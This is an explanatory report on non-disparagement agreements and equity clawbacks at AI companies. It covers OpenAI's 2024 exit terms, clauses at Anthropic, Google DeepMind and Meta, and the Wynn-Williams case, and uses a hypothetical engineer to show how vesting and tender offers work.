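# Non-disparagement agreements and equity clawbacks at AI companies

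## What AI company staff sign and how they are paid

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a company. In an equity clawback, a company cancels or takes back shares, or similar rights, that a worker has already earned. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told departing staff that they risked losing equity they had earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise it. The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees in a memo, reported by NBC Los Angeles, that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. On 4 June, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, calling on AI companies to let their staff speak about the dangers of the technology.

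The example of Hanna, an invented software engineer, shows why such a threat could trouble highly paid engineers. She joins a private AI company, one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, and leaves after two and a half years.

### Salary and equity

The company offers Hanna a salary and some equity. Equity is a stake in a company, or a right to acquire one, and its value depends on how well the company does. According to Business Insider, technology workers usually accept a relatively low starting salary in exchange for equity that could be worth millions if the company succeeds.

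AI companies give staff several forms of equity. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option, so the holder gains if the share price rises above that price. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of a share once the holder has met certain conditions. Anthropic has paid staff in options and, increasingly for later hires, in RSUs, according to the National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026). Before its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI used a capped, profit-linked instrument of its own called the profit participation unit (PPU).

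Hanna receives options to buy 48,000 shares at $2 each. She can use none of them on her first day because they have not vested, meaning they are not yet hers. Equity normally vests in instalments as the employee stays in the job. A quarter of Hanna's options vest after one year, and the rest vest in equal monthly parts over the following three years. If she left after eleven months, she would have nothing. When she leaves after thirty months, she has 30,000 vested options, made up of 12,000 from her first anniversary and 1,000 for each of the eighteen months since. The remaining 18,000 lapse.

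That lapse is not a clawback, because Hanna never earned the 18,000 and knew the schedule when she joined. An equity clawback would take back some or all of the 30,000. Business Insider, citing Vox's reporting, quotes Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, who called a threat to do that "egregious and unusual".

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million options on this schedule when he was hired in 2024, at $1.30 a share. By the end of 2025 he could exercise 5,756,350 of them, and another 8,166,670 were not yet exercisable. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on the company's prospectus, gives a share price of $17.66 for that date, so his exercisable options had a paper gain of about $94 million. His salary for the year was $706,250. Some awards also carry a condition unrelated to length of service. The RSUs of Anthropic's chief executive,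 Dario Amodei, vest over time, but only if the company's registration for a public listing also takes effect.

Executives hold far more equity than an engineer like Hanna would, but equity also dominates pay well below the top job. The National Law Review puts typical equity packages for senior AI leaders at growing private companies between $4 million and $15 million, often most of what they earn. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, cites a reported $232 billion for the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees when the company listed. The average is about $44 million per employee, but it is a poor guide to individual holdings because long-serving staff could buy in at much lower prices.

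Equity also differs from salary after an employee leaves. The company cannot take back the salary it has already paid Hanna, but her vested equity remains a claim on the company, governed by documents the company drafted. An employer that pays largely in equity therefore keeps leverage over former staff that it would not have if it had paid them in cash.

### Turning equity into cash

By the time Hanna resigns, a share in her company is worth $50, and her 30,000 vested options carry a paper gain of $1.44 million. To turn the options into shares, she must pay the company $60,000, and she may owe tax too. She then has to find a buyer for the shares before she can spend any of the gain.

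Owners of shares in a private company may be unable to trade them freely, according to a small-business guide by staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator. Shares from certain employee benefit plans are "restricted securities", and reselling them requires a legal exemption. One common option, Rule 144, can set conditions on how long the seller has held the shares, how she sells them and how many she sells at once. Companies may add contractual limits.

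Such shares trade on private marketplaces, where AI companies have become prominent. On one, Forge Global, AI-related deals grew from about 2 per cent of volume in 2022 to 44 per cent in 2025. The National Law Review nonetheless considers this trade small relative to the total equity outstanding, and an individual engineer cannot depend on it to sell shares.

Hanna will most likely wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which holders of a private company's equity may sell some of it to outside investors or back to the company. OpenAI ran one worth $1.5 billion in 2024 and another worth $6.6 billion in October 2025. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports a third in 2026, in which OpenAI bought the shares itself. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic completed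 one worth about $4.66 billion in April 2026 for selected shareholders, including current and former employees.

A tender offer limits who may sell and how much. In October 2025 OpenAI let each person sell up to $30 million, three times the previous limit, and required sellers to have held their shares for at least two years. More than 600 people took part and about 75 sold the maximum, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Those 75 would account for about a third of the money. Many sellers were cashing out for the first time since ChatGPT's launch in 2022. If the company excludes a holder from a sale, she keeps her equity on paper but has to wait for another sale, which the company has no general duty to hold. If she was counting on the money to buy a house, being excluded can hurt her almost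 as much as having her equity cancelled.

A stock-market listing loosens these limits but does not remove them. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Like most newly listed companies, it imposed a lock-up, which Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* defines as an agreement not to sell shares for a fixed period after the listing. IBTimes UK reports that eligible staff and former staff could transfer 10 per cent of their holdings from the first trading day and a further 35 per cent after the company published its annual results for 2026. After that, most employees must use a trading plan in which they commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says they must wait at least 30 days between making a plan and selling, which Anthropic is extending to 60 for many of them. These rules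 are meant to prevent insider trading, and they restrict staff much less than having no market at all. Anthropic and OpenAI were both private in May 2024. OpenAI remained private, and its own listing may slip to 2027.

### The papers

When Hanna joins, she signs an offer letter, an equity agreement, and a confidentiality agreement. The equity agreement typically refers to a longer set of plan rules, which a new employee may never read closely. Engineers who have just accepted a job have little reason to study what could happen to their options when they quit.

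A confidentiality clause, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids a person from revealing specified non-public information. For example, it can stop an employee who has seen unpublished safety test results from releasing them. A business that depends on technical secrets needs some clause of this kind, and even the signatories of the *Right to Warn* letter accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets.

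A non-disparagement clause forbids a person from criticising the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret. Under such a clause, Hanna could break her contract by telling a newspaper that her former employer is careless, even if she relied only on facts the company had published.

A departing employee may also be asked to sign a general release, in which she gives up legal claims against the employer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces US law against discrimination at work, describes the practice in *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*. Many employers offer departing workers money or benefits in return for a release, to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. The agency's sample agreement is a letter in which the employer sets the date the job ends and promises a number of weeks' severance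 pay on top of any unused holiday pay. In exchange, the employee settles all claims that have arisen up to the date of the agreement.

Each side of a contract must give the other something of value, which lawyers call "consideration". The EEOC explains that an employer seeking a release must offer something beyond what the worker already has a right to, so an earned pension benefit or accrued holiday pay doesn't count. Ordinarily, Hanna can compare the extra money with the claims she would give up, and if she refuses, she leaves with everything she had before. Under OpenAI's version, an employee who refused could lose equity they had already earned.

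US law adds further safeguards for discrimination claims. A worker's waiver of these claims is generally valid only if she consents knowingly and voluntarily. Most courts consider all the circumstances, including whether she could understand the text, had time to think and could consult a lawyer. Congress set minimum terms for waiving age discrimination claims, which are available to workers aged 40 and over. In an individual case, the employee must have at least 21 days to consider the offer and seven days to revoke her signature, and the employer must advise her in writing to see a lawyer. No release can stop her from filing a discrimination charge with the EEOC or assisting an EEOC investigation, and an age waiver cannot cover claims that arise after she signs.

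These protections have limits that matter to anyone under financial pressure. In one case the EEOC describes, a woman who was raising her grandchildren and supporting the household on her pay argued that she had no real choice but to sign. The court ruled that neither her money problems nor the prospect of losing her job amounted to duress. In another, the court upheld a release signed by a worker who had taken $100,000 in severance, because she had a college degree and some legal training, a lawyer had represented her, and the text was clear. Most people who sign never try to challenge the document.

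The EEOC's guidance is about waiving discrimination claims. An employer can include other promises in the same document, such as a promise not to disparage. Those promises raise different legal questions, but the departing employee agrees to everything with one signature.

### What outsiders can check

A gag on a former AI company employee can matter to the public as well as to her and the company. Suppose Hanna spent her last year at an AI company testing whether an unreleased model could help someone break into computer networks. She knows the results, whether her managers cut the tests short, and which of the team's recommended safeguards the company skipped. The public could learn little of this by trying the finished product.

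The *Right to Warn* letter centres on this gap. It says that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how good their protective measures are and how serious the various risks may be. According to the letter, the companies had only weak obligations in June 2024 to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Current and former employees were therefore, in its words, "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". The signatories were arguing for their own freedom to speak, so evidence from someone with less at stake would be useful.

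*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on what they publish about their foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products are built. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges that the researchers revised their criteria for the 2025 edition, which may explain part of the drop but less easily explains the low average. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

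Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model at the time. Stanford University (2025) reports that Google was so late with the documentation for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. In the same index, however, AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, climbed from second-to-last place in 2023 to first in 2025. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives.

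The index measures disclosure, not safety. A company could keep its model's architecture secret for commercial reasons and still test the model carefully, so a low score is not evidence of a hidden danger. The scores do support the letter's narrower claim that outsiders depend heavily on what the companies decide to tell them. An insider's account has weaknesses too. Hanna saw her own tests and perhaps little of what happened elsewhere in the company, and she may have left with a grievance. But a regulator or journalist who has heard from her at least knows which test results to ask for.

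## Non-disparagement clauses and how they differ from confidentiality

Hanna knows which test results a regulator or a journalist ought to ask for. Whether she may tell them depends on the agreements she signed. Her confidentiality clause restricts what she can share based on where she got the information, while her non-disparagement clause restricts statements that make the company look bad.

The two promises overlap only partly. If Hanna tells a friend that an unreleased model did very well in a chemistry test, she breaks only the confidentiality clause, because she reveals a secret but praises her former employer. If she says the company was careless to publish its safety report three weeks after releasing a model, she breaks only the non-disparagement clause, because the dates are public on the company's website. If she reveals that managers skipped two safeguards her team had recommended,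 she breaks both.

Defamation law lets a company sue a former employee over a false statement of fact that harms its reputation, even if she has signed nothing. In England she generally has to prove that her statement was true, while in the United States the company usually has to prove that it was false. Both countries protect true statements and give strong protection to honest opinion. A non-disparagement clause removes these defences, because the company only has to show that she promised not to criticise it and then did.

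A dispute at Meta, which develops AI models, depended on this difference. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive there, published a memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta asked an arbitrator, a private judge used in place of a court, to block it. The arbitrator told her to stop disparaging Meta and to stop "further publishing or distributing" the book, according to Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book*. A Meta spokesman said the ruling confirmed that the book was "false and defamatory" and should never have been published. Her publisher, Flatiron Books, replied that the order did not mention the book's claims. Meta had argued that she broke a non-disparagement agreement, and a company can win that argument without anyone deciding whether the book is accurate.

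Exit agreements sometimes also contain a "non-interference" clause, in which the departing employee agrees not to disrupt the company's dealings with its staff, customers, suppliers or investors. Companies mainly want these clauses to stop former employees from luring away colleagues and clients, but loosely worded ones can also cover speech. If a former employee publishes a measured warning about a product and a customer cancels an order, the company could call that interference. Removing a non-disparagement clause therefore does not always leave the person free to criticize the company.

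### What decides how far a clause reaches

A ban on criticism that ends with the job restricts an employee fairly little, since few people publicly attack their employer while it pays them. It restricts her more if it continues after she leaves, when she would otherwise be free to talk. Some clauses last a year or two after that, and others never end. According to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), the *Washington Post* read a contract from the British staff of Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, with a promise that continued after the job ended and had no expiry date. In a fast-moving industry, a lifelong promise also covers things nobody had in mind when it was signed. An engineer who signed one in 2024, thinking of chatbots, would still be barred in 2040 from criticizing whatever the company was building by then.

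It also matters whom the clause protects. Wynn-Williams's agreement barred her from disparaging Meta and its executives, according to Truthout's *A Former Facebook Executive Is Suing Meta Over Their Silencing and Retaliation*. Her memoir includes embarrassing stories about Mark Zuckerberg's meetings with world leaders and alleges that Facebook gave the Chinese government access to its citizens' data. A ban on disparagement covers both, though a reader might think the company has a fair complaint only about the embarrassing stories.

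Non-disparagement clauses can be mutual or one-sided. Under a mutual clause, the company also promises not to disparage the departing employee. A company with thousands of staff cannot control what all of them say, so its promise often covers only official statements or a few named executives. Under a one-sided clause, the company may criticize the employee while she has to keep quiet. Wynn-Williams's lawsuit alleges that Meta did this to her, smearing her in public while preventing her from responding. Meta dismissed her memoir as a "new book of old news", and Engadget reports that numerous former employees publicly disputed her account.

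Many clauses contain exemptions, which lawyers call carve-outs. A typical exemption lets the signer testify in court, talk to a regulator or make a protected disclosure, meaning a report of wrongdoing or danger that no contract can bar. Stating these rights in the contract is useful because most people who sign one know its text better than they know the statute. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who left Google DeepMind in October 2026, posted the clause he had signed there and wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever". According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, the clause had no exemption for protected disclosures. An employee who reads such a clause sees a total ban and needs a lawyer to learn that protected disclosures are still allowed.

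Some agreements also require the signer to keep the clause itself secret. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who revealed OpenAI's exit agreement, wrote in a passage reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog that "even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it". A former employee bound by such a term cannot warn a friend who is about to join the company about the clause, or compare agreements with a colleague who is also leaving. A journalist who quotes her mild praise of the company cannot learn from her that she had agreed not to criticize it.

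A company that sues over a broken contract normally has to prove its loss, and the loss from one critical interview is hard to quantify. Some contracts therefore fix a sum in advance. In Wynn-Williams's case the sum is $50,000 for each alleged breach, according to The News International's *Former Meta employees sues company, says it is trying to silence her* (2026). OpenAI used a different penalty, the loss of vested equity.

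### Hard cases

The definition is easiest to test on opinions about public facts. Alex Turner, a research scientist who quit Google DeepMind over its contract with the US military, gives one in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026). Turner recalls that in February 2025 Demis Hassabis, then the division's chief executive, co-wrote a post announcing new AI principles, which dropped the old bans on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis later claimed in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner concludes that the two statements cannot both be true.

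Both statements were public, and Turner's conclusion is a judgement that readers can check. A confidentiality clause does not cover it, and a defamation claim would have little basis, but a clause like Kirsch's would still forbid it. Elsewhere in the article, Turner describes a 25-page proposal for limits on the military deal, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff who never got back to him. That is inside information, so a confidentiality clause could apply too. A lawyer reviewing such an article before publication would have to check whether each sentence reveals confidential information and whether it disparages the company.

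A resignation post that gives a reason is harder to classify. Josh Engels announced in September 2026 that he had left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In his post, quoted in The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026), he wrote that he had enjoyed his work but saw a "terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years, and that he wanted development to slow down. He did not blame Google, so on a narrow reading of "disparage" he had not disparaged it. A company lawyer could reply that Google builds these systems, and that Engels had called its most important product a danger to the world. The narrow reading seems more natural, but a cautious person who had signed a non-disparagement clause might not want to rely on it.

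Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, worked her last day at Google DeepMind on 20 October 2026 and published a letter on her own website. Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026) reports that she called the job her worst working experience and wrote that no ethical principle could be taken seriously if the company operated in this way. She added that she was speaking for herself and not for Google. Such a disclaimer helps keep the public from mistaking an employee for a spokesperson, but it does not release her from any non-disparagement promise she made as an individual.

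Depending on its wording, a non-disparagement clause can also cover criticism made inside the company. René Mayrhofer, a director for Android security at Google, resigned in June 2026. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) quotes his farewell letter to colleagues, which accused management of having "quietly abandoned" its goal of becoming carbon-neutral. A clause that bars only public criticism would not cover such a letter, but one that bars criticising the company to any person would, even if every reader worked there.

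Now suppose that a regulator asks Hanna whether her managers cut the safety tests short. An honest "yes" reveals a secret and damages the company, so both of her promises, read literally, forbid it. An exemption in the contract matters most in this situation, though the law may also override the contract. An exemption for testimony "required by law" lets Hanna answer a subpoena, but it may not protect her if she contacts the regulator first. In AI, voluntary reports may matter more than subpoenaed testimony, because regulators often do not know which tests to ask about.

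The last case is a refusal to comment. Hanna can always decline an interview, because silence isn't disparagement. But if she explains that she is declining because of her exit agreement, she discloses the agreement. Under OpenAI's terms, that explanation was a breach, even though it contained no criticism and no business secret. Here the secrecy requirement restricts her more than the ban on criticism does.

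### Clauses at four companies

| Company | Where the clause appeared | How long it lasts | Secrecy of the clause | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exit agreement | For life | Signers could not admit that it existed | Withdrew the terms in May 2024 |
| Anthropic | Severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the US | Not public | At least one signer reported a ban on mentioning it | Promised not to enforce it against people who raise safety concerns |
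| Google DeepMind, Britain | Staff contracts, including a confidentiality agreement from 2024 | For life in contracts that staff have described | None reported | Promised not to enforce it against leavers; changed the terms for new hires only |
| Meta | Severance agreement from 2017 | Meta invoked it in 2025 | None reported | Obtained an arbitrator's order against the signer |

How freely people agree to a non-disparagement clause depends partly on when they see it. Job applicants can turn down an offer that includes one, at least in theory, and employees offered severance can weigh the clause against money they weren't already owed. OpenAI staff first saw the clause when they were leaving, after they had earned the equity they risked losing if they refused to sign.

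In mid-2024, a contributor to an online forum, citing private information, claimed that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal the promise. The contributor knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity. Several current and former employees replied that they had signed no such agreement. Their denials appear to have been honest, but they were limited evidence about what others had signed. Another participant pointed out that current OpenAI staff had not seen that company's exit papers either. And a former employee who had signed a secret clause would not have been free to say so.

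Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, then confirmed part of the story in a public reply. He wrote that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied these terms to vested shares and had been removing them from its standard documents since 1 June 2024. He added that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against a person who wanted to raise safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. One former employee responded that his agreement had clearly forbidden him to mention it, and that Anthropic had since released him from it.

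For people without an individual release, the reply fully lifted the secrecy requirement but only partly lifted the ban on criticism. A former employee who thought Anthropic treated its staff badly or misled its customers would have to work out whether this was a "safety" concern before relying on the promise.

A non-disparagement clause in a severance agreement can serve both sides. A company that dismisses someone for good reasons may not want to discuss them in public and may be willing to pay to avoid it, and the employee may prefer the money to an argument. But avoiding a quarrel about one dismissal doesn't require a lifelong ban on all criticism. The employee could instead promise not to complain about her dismissal for a few years, and be free to tell people that she made the promise.

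### Google DeepMind's British contracts

The Google DeepMind clause became public because two people broke it. On 21 October 2026, the day after she left, Liguori told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. She had spent three years at the company, and a clause in her contract restricted her right to give the interview, according to Știrile ProTV's *Val de demisii la Google din cauza contractelor militare pentru inteligența artificială*, which cites the BBC's report. IBTimes UK quotes her as saying that the ban would in principle last for the rest of her life.

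Kirsch posted his clause on the same day. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. An employee who signs such an agreement expects to promise secrecy and may not notice that she is also promising not to criticize the company. Kirsch had already tried to get the clause changed internally by raising it in a formal protected disclosure in September, but by his account nothing happened. He also told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were too weak for the safe use of AI in classified military settings. That statement is an expert's assessment of a serious risk, but it is also disparagement in the ordinary sense of the word.

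Liguori's interview prompted current staff in Britain to reread their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens of them discussed it on an internal messaging platform, and a few posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel about a state that polices what people say. Two current employees spoke to the *Washington Post* on condition of anonymity. One said, according to NDTV, that going public was often the only way for people to learn about the harms of the technology.

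On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson announced that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires, "removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". According to IBTimes UK, the change does not apply to existing contracts, and new hires must still refrain from criticism while they work there. Google also said it encourages open dialogue about safety and gives staff internal channels for raising concerns.

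By saying that Google had removed the restriction on former employees, the spokesperson confirmed that it had existed. Neither the statement nor the published accounts show how many people signed it. Those accounts rest on Kirsch's post, the contract that the *Post* read and the word of a few employees.

Staff asked Google to delete the term from the older contracts too. If the company does not intend to use the term, it would lose almost nothing by deleting it, and employees would gain a good deal. Spider's Web notes that such an assurance does not remove the provision from a signed contract. An executive gave this assurance in an internal discussion, and his successors may decide differently. It also covers only people who have left, so it does not protect an employee who criticises the company and stays. Two colleagues who resign on the same day may have different rights because one joined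 in 2024 and the other in November 2026.

Spider's Web also presents the opposing argument that criticising an employer does not make an employee impartial. She may misjudge a risk, lack the business context or dislike a decision that the company had every right to make. These are good reasons for readers to treat her criticism with care, but weaker reasons for preventing them from hearing it, particularly as Google is free to reply.

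A union might eventually take the matter up. On 12 November two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body for such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot at Google DeepMind. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED, puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000. By 1 December a vote was approaching, and Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) puts the number of London staff whom the union would represent at 1,200. The organisers' main demand is a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially work on automated killing and surveillance. The non-disparagement clause did not start the campaign, but a recognised union would give staff a way, which they lack as individuals, to press for changes to existing contracts.

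### Meta's order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Google and Anthropic promised not to enforce their clauses, at least in some circumstances, but Meta enforced its own. Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy from 2011 until 2017, when the company fired her and she signed the severance agreement. Meta has since pointed out that she accepted a payout of $780,000.

She describes the bargain differently in the lawsuit she filed in June 2026. She alleges that she had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars of her own money for travel by Zuckerberg and other executives, and that Meta would reimburse her only if she signed. She also alleges that Meta tied the agreement to health cover for her and her two children while she was ill. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are correct, part of what Meta offered for her silence was money it already owed her, which would make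 the deal more like OpenAI's than an ordinary severance agreement is.

Meta later announced that it would stop forcing sexual harassment claims into arbitration, and then that it would not require employees to sign agreements that hid workplace misconduct. Wynn-Williams says she began to speak about her experiences after this apparent change of policy. But her 2017 agreement remained in force, and Meta used it within days of the book's publication. The Google DeepMind staff worry about the same risk, that a company can announce a change in its future practice without altering existing contracts.

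Under the arbitrator's order, the author could not promote her book, but the publisher went on selling and promoting it. Flatiron said the order had no impact on Macmillan, its parent company. If each breach costs $50,000, sixteen breaches would cost $800,000, more than the entire payout. Her lawsuit also accuses Meta of monitoring her public appearances and demanding to know about future ones. Whatever one thinks of the methods she alleges, a company can't enforce a ban on criticism without some monitoring of what the person says.

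*Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order* (Berg, 2026) reports that the former director, who wrote *Careless People*, accuses Meta of violating her First Amendment right to free speech by going to an arbitrator. At a hearing on 20 August 2026, she urged a federal judge in California to throw out the arbitrator's preliminary decision. The book had been on sale for seventeen months, and she was still asking for permission to promote it. Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she took the money, according to *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026).

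## How OpenAI made vested equity depend on signing

OpenAI offered departing staff no new money for promising not to disparage the company, only the equity they had already earned. By contrast, Sarah Wynn-Williams's similar agreement with Meta came with a payout of $780,000. OpenAI relied on a short condition in the equity documents that staff had accepted when they joined.

### Profit participation units

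OpenAI's profit participation units (PPUs) gave staff a claim on the company's future profits, up to a cap. The National Law Review wrote that OpenAI did not disclose the caps or individual grant sizes, but Business Insider reported a package of $300,000 in salary and about $500,000 a year in units.

OpenAI managed the units through a holding company called Aestas. The first page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) warns that the company may never make a profit and is free to reinvest all its cash flow. Holders therefore could not count on a payout, and they needed the company's consent to transfer their units. In practice they depended on tender offers. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) described these sales as the only way to get value from the equity in the near term,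 because no public listing was expected soon and OpenAI had become too expensive to acquire.

### The release due within 60 days

Units vested on the same four-year schedule as Hanna's options, but an employee could still lose them after they vested. Under the Aestas agreement, an employee who left had 60 days to sign a general release of her claims against the company. If she missed the deadline, OpenAI would cancel all her units as of the day she left, and she would have to repay any profits she had received on them since then. If an employee died, her estate also had to sign a release, or the family would lose the units.

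A new employee who noticed this condition had little reason to worry, because someone who leaves on good terms and doesn't plan to sue normally gives up little by signing a release. But the agreement also required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". OpenAI would write the release, and employees would see it only when they left.

Those words probably did not allow OpenAI to add any terms it liked. The condition describes a release of claims about events up to the employee's departure, while a non-disparagement clause restricts what she may say for the rest of her life. An employee could have argued that a release of claims alone was enough, but to test that argument she would have had to send OpenAI her own release and risk losing her units if she was wrong.

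### What staff received when they left

Vox published a separation letter and a general release from OpenAI (2024), with the employee's name removed. The letter repeats the 60-day deadline. Under the first of the release's 25 numbered paragraphs, in return for signing, the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". The release offers no severance pay.

In return, she gave up her legal claims over anything that had happened before she signed, including claims for retaliation, defamation and whistleblowing. She promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". That qualification might have protected a casual remark to a friend, but was unlikely to protect a critical interview. The promise had no end date, and OpenAI made no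 matching promise about her. Another clause barred her from interfering with the company's relations with its staff, suppliers and investors.

She also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", so even admitting that the non-disparagement clause existed was a violation. She could show the terms to her lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family, but if her husband told her brother-in-law about them, she was liable for the breach.

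The release exempted giving information to state and federal agencies, taking part in investigations, and speaking about sexual harassment. These exemptions made it less restrictive in this respect than Andreas Kirsch's clause at Google DeepMind. But most of what worried OpenAI's safety researchers in 2024 broke no law, so there was often no agency with a clear duty to act on it. The exemptions did not cover speaking to journalists or the public.

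Under another paragraph, an employee who signed could still lose her equity because of what she said later. If OpenAI established that she had broken the agreement, it could recover its legal fees and anything it had given her under the agreement, expressly including equity. A private arbitrator in San Francisco would hear any dispute.

The release lapsed unless the employee signed it within seven days. Federal law requires 21 days for a waiver of age discrimination claims, which the release also covered. If she missed the seven-day deadline, she needed a new release from OpenAI to meet the 60-day deadline, which kept running. Vox reported that when one employee asked for two more weeks to review the documents, a company representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Most departing employees signed the release.

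### Cancellation, removal and exclusion

Vox found three ways OpenAI could deprive a former employee of the value of her vested units. The company could cancel them if she did not sign the release, reduce them to zero after firing her, or exclude her from tender offers.

Vox wrote that OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of any employee it terminated. The clause in the Aestas agreement is somewhat narrower. It let OpenAI cancel a person's vested units "at the sole and absolute discretion of the Company", but only after removing her as a member of Aestas on certain grounds. These included "Cause", a good-faith finding that her continued membership would be "materially adverse to the interests of the Company", and breaches of some technical ownership rules. Losing her job was not enough by itself. OpenAI could also remove a member for leaking confidential information, but that was not one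 of the grounds for cancelling her units.

"Materially adverse" is vague enough to worry a critic, because an executive might believe in good faith that a researcher's public attacks were damaging the company. The clause seems to fit people OpenAI was forcing out better than people who had already resigned, because the company treated a person who resigned as having withdrawn from membership on her last day. But former employees without a lawyer could hardly have been sure of that. Cancellation also took effect from the date of the offending act, so the employee would have to return any profits paid to her after that date.

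OpenAI needed no such grounds to exclude someone from tender offers. The manager of Aestas, another OpenAI company, decided who could sell, how many units, when and at what price. Vox describes a former employee who declined to sign the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers, in which it no longer threatened to cancel his equity but threatened to block him from selling it. If he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or any other sale the company arranged. According to CNBC, the exit papers also limited sales to people who complied with all company policies, "as determined by OpenAI".

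A company that only bars former employees from selling their units can truthfully say that it has never taken back anyone's equity, because the units stay in their accounts. OpenAI's leaders said in May 2024 that they had never clawed back vested equity. That could have been true even if the company had barred every critic from selling.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI barred anyone from selling. A spokesperson told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed on leaving. If that is accurate, the company threatened exclusion without carrying it out. The statement does not rule out other unequal treatment, however. In at least two tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million each and current employees up to $10 million. Former employees also typically sold months later. Those who had joined competitors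 sold in separate, direct deals. OpenAI explained in an internal document that the law required it to share certain information with everyone in a tender offer, and that it did not want to give rivals' staff its financial data.

The agreement also let OpenAI buy out a former employee at any time, with or without her consent, for the "Fair Market Value" of her units. This power alarmed former staff in the weeks after Vox's reports. Staff had told the US tax authorities that their grants were worth $0 on the day they received them, and some asked whether OpenAI could now buy them out for nothing. The fear was probably exaggerated, because a claim on future profits can be worth nothing for tax purposes when it is granted and a great deal five years later. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

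### A holding of $2 million

Suppose Hanna had worked at OpenAI and left in early 2024 with vested units worth $2 million at the latest tender price. Those units would be worth nearly seven times the annual salary Business Insider reported.

| What OpenAI does | What Hanna owns | What she can sell at the next tender offer |
|---|---|---|
| Uses none of its powers | Units worth $2 million | Up to $2 million |
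| Cancels her units because she has not signed | Nothing | Nothing |
| Removes her for cause and cancels her units | Nothing | Nothing |
| Excludes her from tender offers | Units worth $2 million | Nothing |

Even if OpenAI uses none of its powers, she depends on the company to arrange a sale. Former employees can sell up to $2 million in each tender offer, which equals her holding, so she can sell everything in one. A former colleague with $5 million would need three, and OpenAI told staff only that it would try to hold one about every year.

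If OpenAI cancels Hanna's units for either reason, she loses the whole $2 million. She may also owe the company money if it has already paid her a share of its profits.

If OpenAI excludes her from tender offers, she could still become rich if the company distributes profits or if it lists on the stock market and she sells her shares. Until then, she has no cash from her units, even if their price doubles and they are worth $4 million on paper. OpenAI was still private in late 2026, so by then she would have been waiting for more than two years. Exclusion also gives the company a longer hold over her than cancellation does. She has little left to lose by speaking once her units are cancelled, but if she is only excluded, she can keep hoping that the company will let her into the next sale.

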